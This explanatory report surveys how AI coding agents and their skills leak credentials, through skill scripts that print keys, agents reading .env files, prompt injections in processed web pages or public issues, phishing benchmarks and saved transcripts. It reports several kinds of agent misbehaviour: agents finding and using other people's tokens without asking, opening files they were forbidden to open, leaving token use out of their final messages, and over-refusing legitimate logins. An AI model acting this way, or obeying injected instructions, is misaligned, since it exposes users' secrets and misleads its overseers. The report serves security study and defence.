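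Chen and colleagues give the example of a skill for Google Workspace, Google's office software. One statement in its JavaScript code prints two login tokens in full, in a line of this form:

`{"tokens":{"access_token":"…","refresh_token":"…"}}`

The access token opens the account for a limited time, and the refresh token can be exchanged for new access tokens. A programmer testing the script in a terminal might well want to see both to check that the login worked. When an agent runs the script, the tokens enter the model's context, where a later prompt injection can instruct the model to reveal them. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak in a sandbox using such an injection. They say developers routinely add lines that print credentials while testing and forget to remove them before publishing.

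The usual advice on writing skills is to have scripts print a lot. Agent Skills' *Using scripts in skills*, the guide that accompanies the skill format, recommends detailed error messages because agents read both stdout and stderr (the stream for error messages) to decide what to do next. Its example repeats the rejected value, which is helpful for a file format but would expose a password. The guide also rules out password prompts, because an agent can't answer them, so scripts have to get credentials another way, such as from a command-line flag or an environment variable. It doesn't warn against printing those credentials.

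### Running skills with fake keys

Chen and colleagues took a stratified random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a website that lists skills from public GitHub repositories. They then narrowed the sample in four steps:

1. **Filtering.** A keyword search and an analysis of the code's structure picked out 3,156 skills that seemed to handle credentials in a risky way, for example by passing a key to a print statement or a web request.
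2. **Ordinary runs.** The researchers had Claude Code use each skill three times in an isolated container. They planted fake keys in environment variables, configuration files and command arguments. Each key carried a marker unique to that skill, so they could recognise it in the output, in files or in network traffic.
3. **Runs under attack.** They ran each skill three more times with a prompt injection in the content it processed, such as a web page with an instruction to output the API key. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attack run, and 1,427 did.
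4. **Review.** Three researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. A skill that sends a key to the service it says it uses is doing its job, so they cleared 907 skills on such grounds. They classed 437 as vulnerable through negligence and 83 as malicious.

The 520 affected skills make up 3.1% of the sample. The negligent ones contained 1,371 separate issues:

| Type of issue | Issues | Share of issues | Skills |
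|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Printed or logged information | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Hard-coded credentials | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Insecure handling, such as passwords in command arguments | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Leftover files, such as shell histories | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

Some skills appear in more than one row.

The 73.5% is a share of the issues in skills that the researchers had already found to be negligent, so it doesn't measure how many skills leak. The 352 skills that printed or logged sensitive information are 2.1% of the sample, or about one in 48. A skill with five careless print statements can count five times in the 73.5%, and the average skill in this group had nearly three issues. Including the malicious skills' 337 issues lowers the share to 59%.

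The first row also covers slightly more than debug output, because it includes information exposed in API responses. Chen and colleagues mention user IDs among the values that developers print, but a user ID usually grants no access by itself.

### Whether debug logging is the main leak path

Counting skills instead of issues gives the same ranking. Negligent skills that printed or logged sensitive information outnumbered those that contained hard-coded credentials by more than three to one. Of all 520 affected skills, including the malicious ones, 394 leaked through stdout.

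The method favoured this result, though, because a skill reached the reviewers only if it showed signs of a leak while running. That check would detect a key that a script prints but miss one in an unused file. Chen and colleagues still report 54 skills with hard-coded credentials that never leaked at run time, which is hard to reconcile with that procedure. Other skills like these may have been excluded before the review.

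In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence that hard-coded keys are a small problem in skills. They searched 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub and found only 12 working embedded credentials, about 0.005% of the number of skills searched. Chen and colleagues found hard-coded credentials in 0.6% of their sample, but they did not limit their count to working ones. Holzbauer and colleagues suggest that developers take more care because they know the code is public.

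A researcher can show that a skill would print a key, but can't tell from the registry whether it has ever printed a real one. A printed key usually belongs to whoever runs the skill, so it doesn't appear in the published files the way an author's hard-coded key does.

Chen and colleagues also connect the hard-coded credentials to AI coding tools, because about 72% of the affected skills had commit messages that mentioned tools such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. But they give no comparable figure for skills without hard-coded credentials. People who write skills for AI agents presumably use AI to write code more than most programmers do, so 72% might be normal for agent skills.

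### How many skills leaked only under attack

Of the 437 negligent skills, only 200 leaked consistently without an attacker. The other 237 leaked under attack but in at most one of the three ordinary runs.

The paper's summary of its results obscures this by reporting that 466 affected skills leaked "during normal execution." By the study's own threshold, at most 283 of the 520 leaked consistently in ordinary runs, and that count includes the malicious ones. So the 466 must include skills that leaked mainly under attack.

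The skill is also less clearly at fault in these cases. If the API key is in an environment variable and a web page contains an instruction to output it, an agent that obeys can print the variable itself, whatever the skill's code does. Chen and colleagues monitored the agent's output as well as the logs, so some of the 237 cases may be better evidence about Claude Code's resistance to prompt injection than about the skill. The user's key still leaks in those cases, but removing a print statement from the skill wouldn't prevent it.

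### Reading the code of a whole registry

Li and colleagues studied every skill on ClawHub, the public registry for the AI agent OpenClaw. Their snapshot from March 2026 has 48,682 skills by 17,130 authors, and 44.3% of them contain executable code. The researchers looked for printed credentials by analysing this code without running it.

They wrote a query that follows data through a program, from places where it reads a possible secret to places where it prints or logs something. The query would match this invented script:

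```
url = os.environ["DATABASE_URL"]
print("connecting to", url)
```

It wouldn't match if the script first passed `url` through a function whose name suggested redaction.

The query matched 2,511 skills, or 5.2% of the registry. Many of these matches were harmless, since environment variables also hold ordinary settings such as host names and folder paths. Li and colleagues therefore looked for signs of a credential from three lines before the print statement to four lines after it, and found them in 433 skills.

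One researcher then read all 433 cases and confirmed that 22 skills printed a real secret. A second researcher independently checked 150 cases and agreed on every one. Li and colleagues also tried a language model as the reviewer. Between 81% and 89% of the leaks it reported were real, but it missed five or six of the 22.

That left 2,075 skills with a match but no sign of a credential nearby. In a random sample of 100, six printed a real secret. In five of those six, the program had read the secret in a different function or file, so searching more lines around the print statement wouldn't have helped. At that 6% rate, there would be about 125 more leaking skills. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, with a 95% interval of 2.8% to 12.5%, or about 58 to 259 skills.

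Li and colleagues also ran four of the suspected stdout leaks in a sandbox and reproduced three. Printed credentials were the rarest weakness they confirmed by hand. By comparison, 315 skills had a flaw that let an agent's input run commands or code.

### Both studies on one denominator

The results are easier to compare as shares of all the skills each study covered:

| Measure | Skills | Total | Rate |
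|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chen and colleagues, printed or logged information | 352 | 17,022 | 2.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, the same in ordinary runs | 115 to 200 | 17,022 | 0.7% to 1.2% |
| Li and colleagues, confirmed | 22 | 48,682 | 0.05% |
| Li and colleagues, confirmed and estimated | about 147 | 48,682 | 0.3% (0.16% to 0.58%) |

The second row is calculated from the published totals, because Chen and colleagues don't say how many of the 352 skills were among the 237 that leaked mainly under attack. If the 352 included all 237, 115 would remain. The upper limit is 200, the number of negligent skills that leaked consistently in ordinary runs.

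The headline rates, 2.1% and 0.05%, differ by a factor of about 46. Li and colleagues describe the rates in other registries as "of the same order" as their own, but that is hard to defend for these two figures. Adding their estimate of missed leaks reduces the factor to about seven. Also leaving out the skills that leaked mainly under attack reduces it to between two and four. The two ranges then almost meet, with the lower one ending at 0.58% and the higher one starting at 0.7%.

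Prompt injection could therefore explain much of the gap, since Li and colleagues counted print statements in code without using an attack. For skills that print a secret in ordinary use, a rate between 0.2% and 1.2% fits both studies. The 0.05% figure is a poor summary of the November study because it leaves out leaks that the study's own sample showed to exist.

### What counts as a leak

In Li and colleagues' data, the leak rate depends heavily on what counts as a leak. For one query on one registry, the rate is 5.2% for a possible secret reaching a print statement, 0.9% for a match with signs of a credential nearby, and 0.05% for a confirmed secret. A study that counted every possible secret would have reported about a hundred times as many leaks as one that counted only confirmed secrets.

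Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports a still higher rate for ClawHub. Snyk, which sells security tools, scanned the 3,984 skills on the registry in February 2026 and classed 283 (7.1%) as exposing credentials. It counted skills whose instructions make the agent handle a secret in plain text. One email skill has the agent save an API key to its memory and give the user an inbox address that contains the key. The key reaches the model without a script printing it, so Li and colleagues' query would not find this case.

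Chen and colleagues read both the code and the instructions, and judged that 76.3% of the affected skills leaked through a combination of the two. A search for print statements in the code would have missed any of their 352 skills that leaked because of instructions in SKILL.md to pass a key around.

A looser definition of a secret probably explains less of the gap. The markers in the fake keys are good evidence, because a host name or variable name wouldn't contain one. But Chen and colleagues also discuss skills that print user IDs and service addresses, so their reviewers may have counted some values that Li and colleagues would have rejected.

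### What each method misses

Running a skill can reveal secrets that are hard to find in the code, such as a password that an error message repeats. But fake keys change how a skill behaves. The real service will normally reject them, so code that runs only after a successful login may never run. Error-handling code will run more often than it would with working keys, and secrets commonly appear in error messages. The test could therefore overcount some leaks and undercount others. Each run also stopped after two minutes.

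Chen and colleagues ran only the skills that passed their first filter, which didn't follow a secret from one variable to another. If a script copied a key into a variable called `x` and printed `x`, the filter could discard the skill before anyone ran it. Five of the six extra leaks in Li and colleagues' sample involved secrets the program had read in another function or file. The filter could easily have missed leaks like those, which would make the 2.1% too low.

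Li and colleagues' query covers code that rarely runs, but it only tracks secrets read from a fixed list of sources, mainly environment variables and credential files. A token that a service returns after login isn't on the list, so the query could miss a script that prints one. Their code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, although 14.1% of the skills contain shell scripts, which can print environment variables by running `env`.

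### Differences between the registries

According to SkillsMP, the site automatically collects skills from GitHub repositories with at least two stars. Authors don't have to submit anything, so a skill written for personal use can appear there. On ClawHub, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, authors upload their skills, and the site hosts the files itself and reviews them. People who deliberately publish a skill may clean it up first, which would help explain ClawHub's lower rate.

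ClawHub's automated security scans are a less convincing explanation. *After the Party* (2026) compares three scanners on the 61,990 ClawHub skills checked by all three, and the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). Scanners that disagree this often can't have reliably removed skills that print credentials.

The number of scripts doesn't explain the gap either. Holzbauer and colleagues found scripts in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills, compared with 11.8% to 15.7% on GitHub and two other marketplaces. More scripts should mean more printed secrets, so ClawHub should have the higher rate. SkillsMP wasn't in that comparison, but Chen and colleagues' keyword search flagged source code in 6,893 of their 17,022 skills, so at least 40% of their sample contained code, which is close to ClawHub's share.

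The registries partly overlap. Some of the malicious skills that Chen and colleagues describe came from a GitHub collection of OpenClaw skills. In *Inside the Skill Market*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 11,497 software engineering skills from four marketplaces, including ClawHub and SkillsMP, and found that 6.3% appeared on more than one.

Copied skills make both rates harder to interpret. Skill authors often copy and edit an existing SKILL.md file, as *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) explains, and registries don't record the connection. Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of near-identical skills on ClawHub but counted every copy separately. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), SkillsMP listed 73,193 skills from 8,909 repositories in January 2026, or about eight per repository. One developer's debugging habits can therefore affect several entries. If every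 skill were independent, chance alone would move Chen and colleagues' 2.1% by only about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, but related skills make the real uncertainty larger.

Even the size of ClawHub is uncertain. Holzbauer and colleagues report 18,412 skills on 9 March 2026, while Li and colleagues collected 48,682 that month from a public mirror. Growth may explain some of the difference, or the mirror may keep skills that the registry no longer lists. If skills that leak credentials were more common among those still listed, users would face a higher rate than 0.3%.

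Running Chen and colleagues' sandbox test on ClawHub would show how much of the remaining gap comes from differences between the registries and how much from differences in method. SkillsMP has grown since the April study. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* reports more than two million listings there, about twelve times as many as Chen and colleagues sampled from.

### From skills to users

Neither rate is the chance that a particular user leaks a key, because people install some skills far more than others. *After the Party* reports that the most popular 10% of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads. A print statement in one of these popular skills could expose more keys than the same line in a hundred rarely downloaded ones.

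Users show little sign of avoiding risky skills. Li and colleagues confirmed weaknesses in 381 skills, which had a median of 1,154 downloads, compared with 1,041 for the whole registry. Only 22 of the 381 printed secrets, so the median mostly reflects skills with other flaws.

The difference between the rates still matters to someone who installs many skills. If a developer installed 20 skills chosen at random, the chance that at least one printed a secret would be about 34% at a rate of 2.1%, 6% at 0.3%, and less than 1% at 0.05%.

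Print statements can also be harder to deal with than hard-coded keys. After Chen and colleagues reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hard-coded cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks (separate copies of a repository). The owner of a hard-coded key can make every copy harmless by revoking the key, but the author of a skill that prints its users' keys can't revoke them. Each copy of the skill will go on exposing keys until somebody edits it or people stop using it.

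## Whether agents that debug on their own leak more

A skill prints a key because its author wrote a careless line, but an agent that is debugging chooses its own commands, so it might expose secrets more often than a programmer fixing the same fault. No published study appears to compare the two directly. Such a study would have to give people and agents the same broken programs, with access to the same secrets, and count the secrets in the output.

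As the example of the failed database login showed, a secret in an agent's output reaches more places than one in a programmer's terminal. There are good reasons to expect that agents also print secrets more often, but this is much less certain because nobody has measured the rate for agents or for people.

### Many commands and few people watching

Agents run many commands. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 command-line sessions, or about 59 per session. That count comes from an early version of the collection by Baumann and colleagues, and the later version, with almost 18,000 sessions, averages about 110 calls per session. Jha and colleagues describe how the agent also receives error messages, failing tests and logs as input so that it can try again. A fault that takes five attempts to fix can therefore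 produce five sets of output, any of which might contain a password.

Few people read this output as it appears. Jha and colleagues divide coding tools into six levels of autonomy, from zero to five. At level three, the agent runs commands and a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At level four, the person approves only the finished result, such as a pull request, and may never see the command that printed a password.

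Having a person approve each command doesn't help much either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. In a test that Anthropic paid for, 1,053 professional testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

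The test supported Anthropic's decision to replace these prompts with an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' own code and data also weren't at risk, which may have made them careless. But the commands in the test were obviously dangerous, whereas `env` looks harmless, so people are unlikely to do better at spotting a command that will print a secret.

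Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode, a model reviews shell commands before they run but never receives their output, and that file reads skip the review. A second check examines the output for hostile instructions, but not for secrets. Auto mode can therefore stop an agent from sending a password to a stranger's server, but the agent can read the password from a configuration file without review.

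### Tests with .env files

Many projects keep their secrets in a `.env` file, a plain list of names and values that developers normally leave out of Git. It is an obvious place to look when a program can't log in to something. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that if Claude Code is allowed to read the file, its contents become part of the tool output.

*LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets* (Roleke, 2025) tested how often coding agents leak secrets. Roleke put realistic fake secrets into six open-source projects and ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on them. A proxy server between the agents and the model providers recorded everything the agents sent.

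| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Help configure the project | Every agent sent at least one secret from every project, on every run |
| Invent a task and carry it out | Agents sent fewer secrets, and two sent none from one of the projects |
| Add a small feature | Much the same as for an invented task |
| Help set up the project without leaking secrets | Claude sent more secrets than it did without the warning |
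| Add a feature, and never open `.env` or `.yml` files | Agents still opened forbidden files |

The first result is unsurprising, because it is hard to configure a project without reading its configuration, and a programmer would have opened the same file. The fourth is ambiguous, since an agent might reasonably take "leaking" to mean publishing a secret rather than reading one. The last result is the most worrying, because the instruction was clear and the task didn't require the secrets.

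Roleke's company sells a gateway that removes secrets before they reach a model provider, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. His article also covers models from 2025. It shows that agents read these files unprompted, but six projects are too few to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work.

Tang and colleagues provide broader evidence that agents ignore explicit instructions. They used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes they kept, 38.3% involved an agent breaking an explicit constraint, the most common type of failure. The share was 49.5% in command-line sessions and 32.3% in code editors.

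These figures are shares of complaints, not of sessions, and possibly few of the complaints involve secrets. If an agent read a `.env` file and nobody noticed, the data wouldn't include it. Still, a written rule is weak protection. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* calls an instruction not to read secrets "a preference, not enforcement", and warns that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to avoid.

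A secret can also become available to an agent before the model takes any action. Goldberg reports in *From .env to Leakage* that Claude Code loaded `.env` files automatically. A user discovered this when his login failed because Claude Code was using a proxy address from one of his project folders. Loading a file into a program's memory doesn't send it to the model, but a later command that prints environment variables could reveal secrets the user never meant to load. Goldberg's company, Knostic, sells software that monitors coding agents.

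### What agents do when a login fails

Some agents look for other credentials when the ones they have don't work. Anthropic, which keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task. Without asking anyone, it began searching environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens. In another case, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

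A text search for the word "token" prints every line that contains it, so an agent that needs one working key could bring a dozen into its context window.

Anthropic's post refers to similar behaviour described in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video by Papirus about that report, describes a test in which a user asked the model to open a GitHub pull request. The model wasn't logged in, so it found and used another person's access token on the system. In a second case it used a Slack token it had found on the machine. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists cases in which the model obtained credentials for messaging, source control and Anthropic's own API from running programs.

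All these cases come from Anthropic's disclosures, and the company presumably chose them because they were striking. Anthropic doesn't say how many uneventful sessions there were for each one. A laboratory's internal machines may also have more unguarded tokens than most machines do.

Dhuri (2026) tested a similar situation in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. The agent's own token had expired or was for the wrong system, and a more powerful token was in a file that the task didn't require. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model) each worked on five such projects under three conditions: with no rules file, with a rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. For these projects, the rules file prohibited agents from using any credential they hadn't received for the task.

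In all five runs without a file and four of the five with the neutral file, OpenCode used the token it had found. With the rules file, it tried to use the token in only one run, and a filter blocked the request. In three of the nine runs where it used the token successfully, OpenCode didn't mention the token in its final message. Claude Code and Codex never used the token.

The choice of agent mattered a great deal. The rule may also have mattered for OpenCode, but five runs per condition are too few to tell. An agent can also leak a token without using it. In two runs, Claude Code reported that it had found the token and left it alone. That was the right decision, but if it had opened the file to find the token, the token was already in the transcript.

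### Log statements in the code that agents write

Agents can also cause leaks after they have finished, by writing log statements that print secrets whenever the program runs. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared logging in 4,550 pull requests by agents and 3,276 by people. In 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes (58.4%), agents changed logging in a smaller share of their pull requests than people did.

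Agents don't seem to log much more than people do. In projects where both changed logging, agents made about 30% more logging changes per 1,000 lines, but this seems to be mainly because their pull requests were smaller, and small pull requests have denser logging whoever writes them. Among pull requests of more than 2,500 lines, the two groups' medians were almost identical, at 1.64 and 1.59 changes per 1,000 lines.

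The study didn't check whether any of the log statements printed secrets. It also excluded print statements and test files, and covered only code that ended up in a pull request. An agent might add `print(url)`, run the program, find the fault and delete the line. The line wouldn't appear in the pull request, but any secret it printed would still be in the transcript.

One project in the study instructs agents to use debugging statements and remove them before committing. None of the ten pull requests covered by that instruction contained debugging statements, although the agents may never have added any. The rule is a sensible way to keep secrets out of production logs, but it doesn't keep them out of the agent's transcript.

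Ouatiti and colleagues conclude that agents ignore requests about logging 67% of the time. This figure matches the ten of only 15 pull requests in which the agent didn't follow an instruction in the linked GitHub issue, so it is a rough estimate. When a project's rules file included instructions to add log statements, agents complied in only three of 36 cases, but some agents may not have received the file. Neither result shows how often an agent would obey an instruction not to log passwords.

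In the main part of the experiment, four agents (the three already mentioned and Google's Gemini CLI) added features to small web applications for payments, claims, scheduling and access control. The 278-word rules file prohibited them from writing secrets into the code or logs. Dhuri searched the added code for secrets and found 29 strings that resembled them, all in test files. Of these, 28 were made-up test values and one was a username. The agents put no secrets in the application code, and no added log line contained a sensitive field.

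That held whether or not the agents had the rules file, so the result can't be attributed to the file. The applications were also very small, with at most 123 lines in the main file, and used SQLite, a database that doesn't normally require a password. A larger system with several outside services would give an agent more opportunities to log something sensitive.

But one run in the same experiment did expose real secrets. Dhuri's setup had mistakenly left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. That run, which used OpenCode, listed its environment variables while working and printed all four.

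### How the risk grows with session length

An agent that runs more commands has more chances to expose a secret. If each shell command had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of showing a secret in its output (a rate invented for illustration), the chance that a session with *n* commands shows at least one secret would be 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

This gives about 0.17% per session with 17 shell commands and about 1.7% with 170. The table's second column uses a rate ten times higher, which is also invented.

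| Shell commands in the session | One result in 10,000 shows a secret | One result in 1,000 shows a secret |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 17 | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 170 | 1.7% | 16% |

In the later version of the collection by Baumann and colleagues, sessions average roughly 110 tool calls, of which more than 45% are shell commands, or about 50 per session. The share of shell results that show a secret is unknown, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on it.

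Dhuri's experiment allows a very rough check. One of 684 valid agent runs printed the API keys, and the runs averaged about 13 tool calls each, so the keys were printed about once in 9,000 calls. This is close to the first invented rate, but partly by luck. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be five times higher or 40 times lower. The keys were also in the environment of every run, which isn't true of all real work, and the count leaves out the fake tokens Dhuri planted in files.

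Real commands aren't independent either. An agent repairing a failed login is much more likely to print a password than one changing a button's colour, and it may print the same password several times. For a given average rate, secrets would therefore appear in fewer sessions than the formula predicts.

The formula also applies to people, so a programmer who ran the same 170 commands would expose the same secrets. The argument that agents leak more is strongest if they run more commands than a person would need for the same repair. That seems likely, but proving it would require counting the commands both use on matching repairs.

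### CredLeakBench and where agents send credentials

An agent can leak a secret by giving it to the wrong website, even if the secret never appears in a log. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for this, using invented services and fake account details. In the directed setting, the user gives the agent a link and asks it to log in. In the autonomous setting, the user asks it only to sort through an inbox, where one email links to a login page. In each setting, half of the test cases are phishing attempts and half are legitimate.

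The leak rate is the share of phishing cases in which the agent submitted any account details. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate cases in which it submitted no form at all. The table omits one of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest leak rate in the directed setting, at 76.7%.

| Model | Leaks, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, directed | False refusals, autonomous |
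|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 6.6% | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 13.7% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 0.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 44.3% |

The agents leaked less when they worked more independently, but Claude Opus 4.8 had also mostly stopped logging in to anything. It leaked in 31.2% of the directed cases and 1.8% of the autonomous ones, while its false refusals rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on phishing and legitimate cases, fell from 81.1% to 54.9%, close to the 50% that an agent would score by never logging in.

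"False refusal" is a harsh name for some of this behaviour. The user had asked the agent only to sort the inbox, and many people would prefer to handle login links themselves. The drop in leaks is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.8 can recognise phishing, but the model's reluctance to act may have been reasonable.

The leak rate also combines mistakes of different seriousness. In some phishing cases, the address was correct but the connection was unencrypted. Sending a password over such a connection is a fault, but a less serious one than giving it directly to a thief. In the directed setting, Opus 4.8 submitted details in 90.6% of the unencrypted cases, compared with 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address. The unencrypted cases account for more than a third of its leaks in that setting.

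CredLeakBench measures where agents send credentials, not what ends up in their logs. The test puts the credentials in the agent's context window before it makes any decision. An agent that recognises every phishing page therefore gets a perfect score, even though its transcript contains the credentials. The results can't show whether an agent that debugs on its own prints more secrets.

### People who paste secrets, and agents with few to find

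People put secrets into transcripts too. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes 230,935 sessions with an agent for security work, in which users pasted API keys and other credentials into their prompts. Most often they pasted a `.env` file with a short instruction such as "here's my env, continue from the failed run". The agent usually used the credential in its next tool call.

In these sessions, the user put the secret in the conversation before the agent had run anything. A search of the transcripts would still count it as a leak from an agent session. Security testers may handle more credentials than most programmers, so this could be less common elsewhere. But it fits Sakib and colleagues' study of pull requests, in which people had added 50 of the 74 working credentials.

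An agent also can't print a secret it can't access. A developer's laptop may hold keys from years of old projects, while a cloud sandbox (a temporary machine for a single task) may hold very few. *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, by derivai, examines an Anthropic agent that people can call from Slack. The agent seems to keep the credentials for connected services outside the virtual machine where it runs commands. If so, running `env` there would reveal little.

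Whether an agent leaks more than a person depends partly on where it works. An agent may well leak less than a programmer on a laptop if it runs in a sandbox that holds no secrets, but it may leak more if it runs on that same laptop. Even in a sandbox, the agent has a secret it could leak once somebody adds a production password so that it can investigate a production fault.

Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5 ahead of most of its earlier models but said the model still sometimes takes reckless actions. Both assessments cover misbehaviour in general, so neither shows how much less often the newer models expose secrets.

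Better behaviour should reduce some leaks more than others. A careful model is less likely to search a computer for other people's tokens, but, like a careful programmer, it may still print a connection string to find out why a login failed. Longer sessions could cancel out the improvement. If the risk per command halved and the number of commands tripled, the risk per session would rise by about half.

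### Agents inside build jobs

Some teams run agents inside CI jobs, for example to review pull requests or sort new issues. Such an agent may have access to the job's secrets while it reads text written by strangers. On a public project, anyone can open an issue containing hidden instructions, and an agent that obeys them could post a token in a public comment. The CI service's masking wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only the build log.

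An agent that debugs on its own usually has nobody there to approve its actions. If Claude Code's auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it normally prompts the user for instructions. Anthropic says it stops the process instead when Claude Code is running unattended.

Dhuri's experiment included a comparable risk. Agents ran unattended in containers, and the material they had to read contained planted instructions to send their token to a particular address. In the 15 runs without a filter, Codex and OpenCode each sent the token once. In the 30 runs with a filter, OpenCode tried to contact the address three times, and the filter blocked every attempt. The tokens were fake and the server was local.

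Results for newer models are better but vary widely. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, it was 5.83% with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. The attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model, and the tests used a web browser, not a build job.

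OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. An outsider can still attempt many injections by opening issues on a public project. If those attacks succeeded as often as in OpenAI's tests, 500 attempts would produce about one success. A job's token should therefore have few permissions and expire quickly, because both limits still apply after an agent has leaked it.

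## Agent transcripts kept on disk and published

A transcript stays on disk after the session ends. In the invented database repair, the agent fixed the fault within minutes, but by then the harness had saved the printed password to a file in the developer's home directory. Whether that matters depends mostly on how long the file is kept and who gets a copy.

### What the agents save

Claude Code keeps its transcripts unencrypted under `~/.claude/projects/` in the user's home directory. Each one is a text file with one JSON record per line. According to Anthropic, it includes commands and their output, the contents of files the agent reads, and any text the user pastes.

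By default, Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days. Users can shorten that to as little as one day, but to save nothing they have to set the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY`. Sessions started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app have no age limit unless the user or their company sets one, so a password printed in one of those sessions could stay on disk for years.

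Claude Code deletes old transcripts during normal sessions, and pauses deletion if a broken settings file leaves the retention period unclear. So somebody who stops using the program presumably keeps their last month of transcripts. The command `claude purge` removes a project's transcripts. Neither the purge nor the automatic clean-up removes heap snapshots, which are copies of the program's memory that a user can make to diagnose a fault in Claude Code. A heap snapshot contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held, so it can leak secrets just as a transcript can, and it stays on disk until someone deletes it.

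Some developers want to keep their transcripts for longer than 30 days so they can look up how an agent solved a problem. Willison (2025), who had 379 megabytes of transcripts, called the 30-day deletion a "nasty default" and recommended a setting of 99,999 days, or about 274 years. A developer who follows this advice also keeps any secrets that commands printed during those sessions.

Codex saves transcripts under `~/.codex` by default. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes one setting that turns off local history and another that caps the size of the history file by dropping its oldest entries. Because the cap is on size, not age, a light user's entries could stay on disk for years. The cap may not cover the conversations themselves. In *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure*, lin-guanguo (2025) describes the history file as an index and reports finding the conversations in separate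 dated files, two of which were 1.6 and 1.7 megabytes. Codex also writes log files and keeps a database for resuming work, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. A user who wants to delete old output would need to check all these places.

The makers' documentation is less helpful for the other two agents, Cursor and Aider. Cursor, an AI code editor, keeps conversations in SQLite database files named `state.vscdb`, according to *ghosttype*, a tool by xFreed0m that searches such files for credentials. Aider, an open-source agent, writes its transcript to `.aider.chat.history.md` in every repository where somebody uses it, according to the blog post *Your AI coding agent has been writing every API key* (2026). This is riskier than keeping the transcript in the home directory, because a developer who commits and publishes the whole project folder will include the transcript unless Git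 is set to ignore it.

Developers can use ghosttype to search their own transcripts for secrets. Its entropy cutoff for possible secrets is 3.0, so the invented password `tulip-4471`, which scores about 3.12, would exceed it. Unless the user turns on masking, the tool writes all the secrets it finds to one report in plain text, along with the 200 characters surrounding each.

### Who can read local transcripts

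Anthropic acknowledges that file permissions are the only protection for Claude Code's transcripts. Permissions can keep out other users of the same machine, but not programs that the developer runs, because those programs have the developer's access. For example, a backup program can copy the transcripts, and a second coding agent can read them.

Employers may also be able to read session transcripts. *Securing Claude Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets organisations monitor their use of its products, now gives access to Claude Code session transcripts. If so, a developer who deletes the local file hasn't necessarily deleted every copy.

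The more serious threat is an infostealer, malware that copies valuable files from a computer and sends them to its operator. Gen Digital, a security company, points out that stolen transcripts can contain source code, internal server names, and keys that users pasted into a conversation.

Infostealers now target AI tools, but it is less clear that they take transcripts. According to *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026), the version of Aoki that Symantec described in October 2026 steals Claude Code's `.claude.json` file, two Codex configuration files and the login tokens of several other assistants. None of these is a transcript. A thief who has them can use the victim's AI account and perhaps the services connected to it, but doesn't get the agent's past output.

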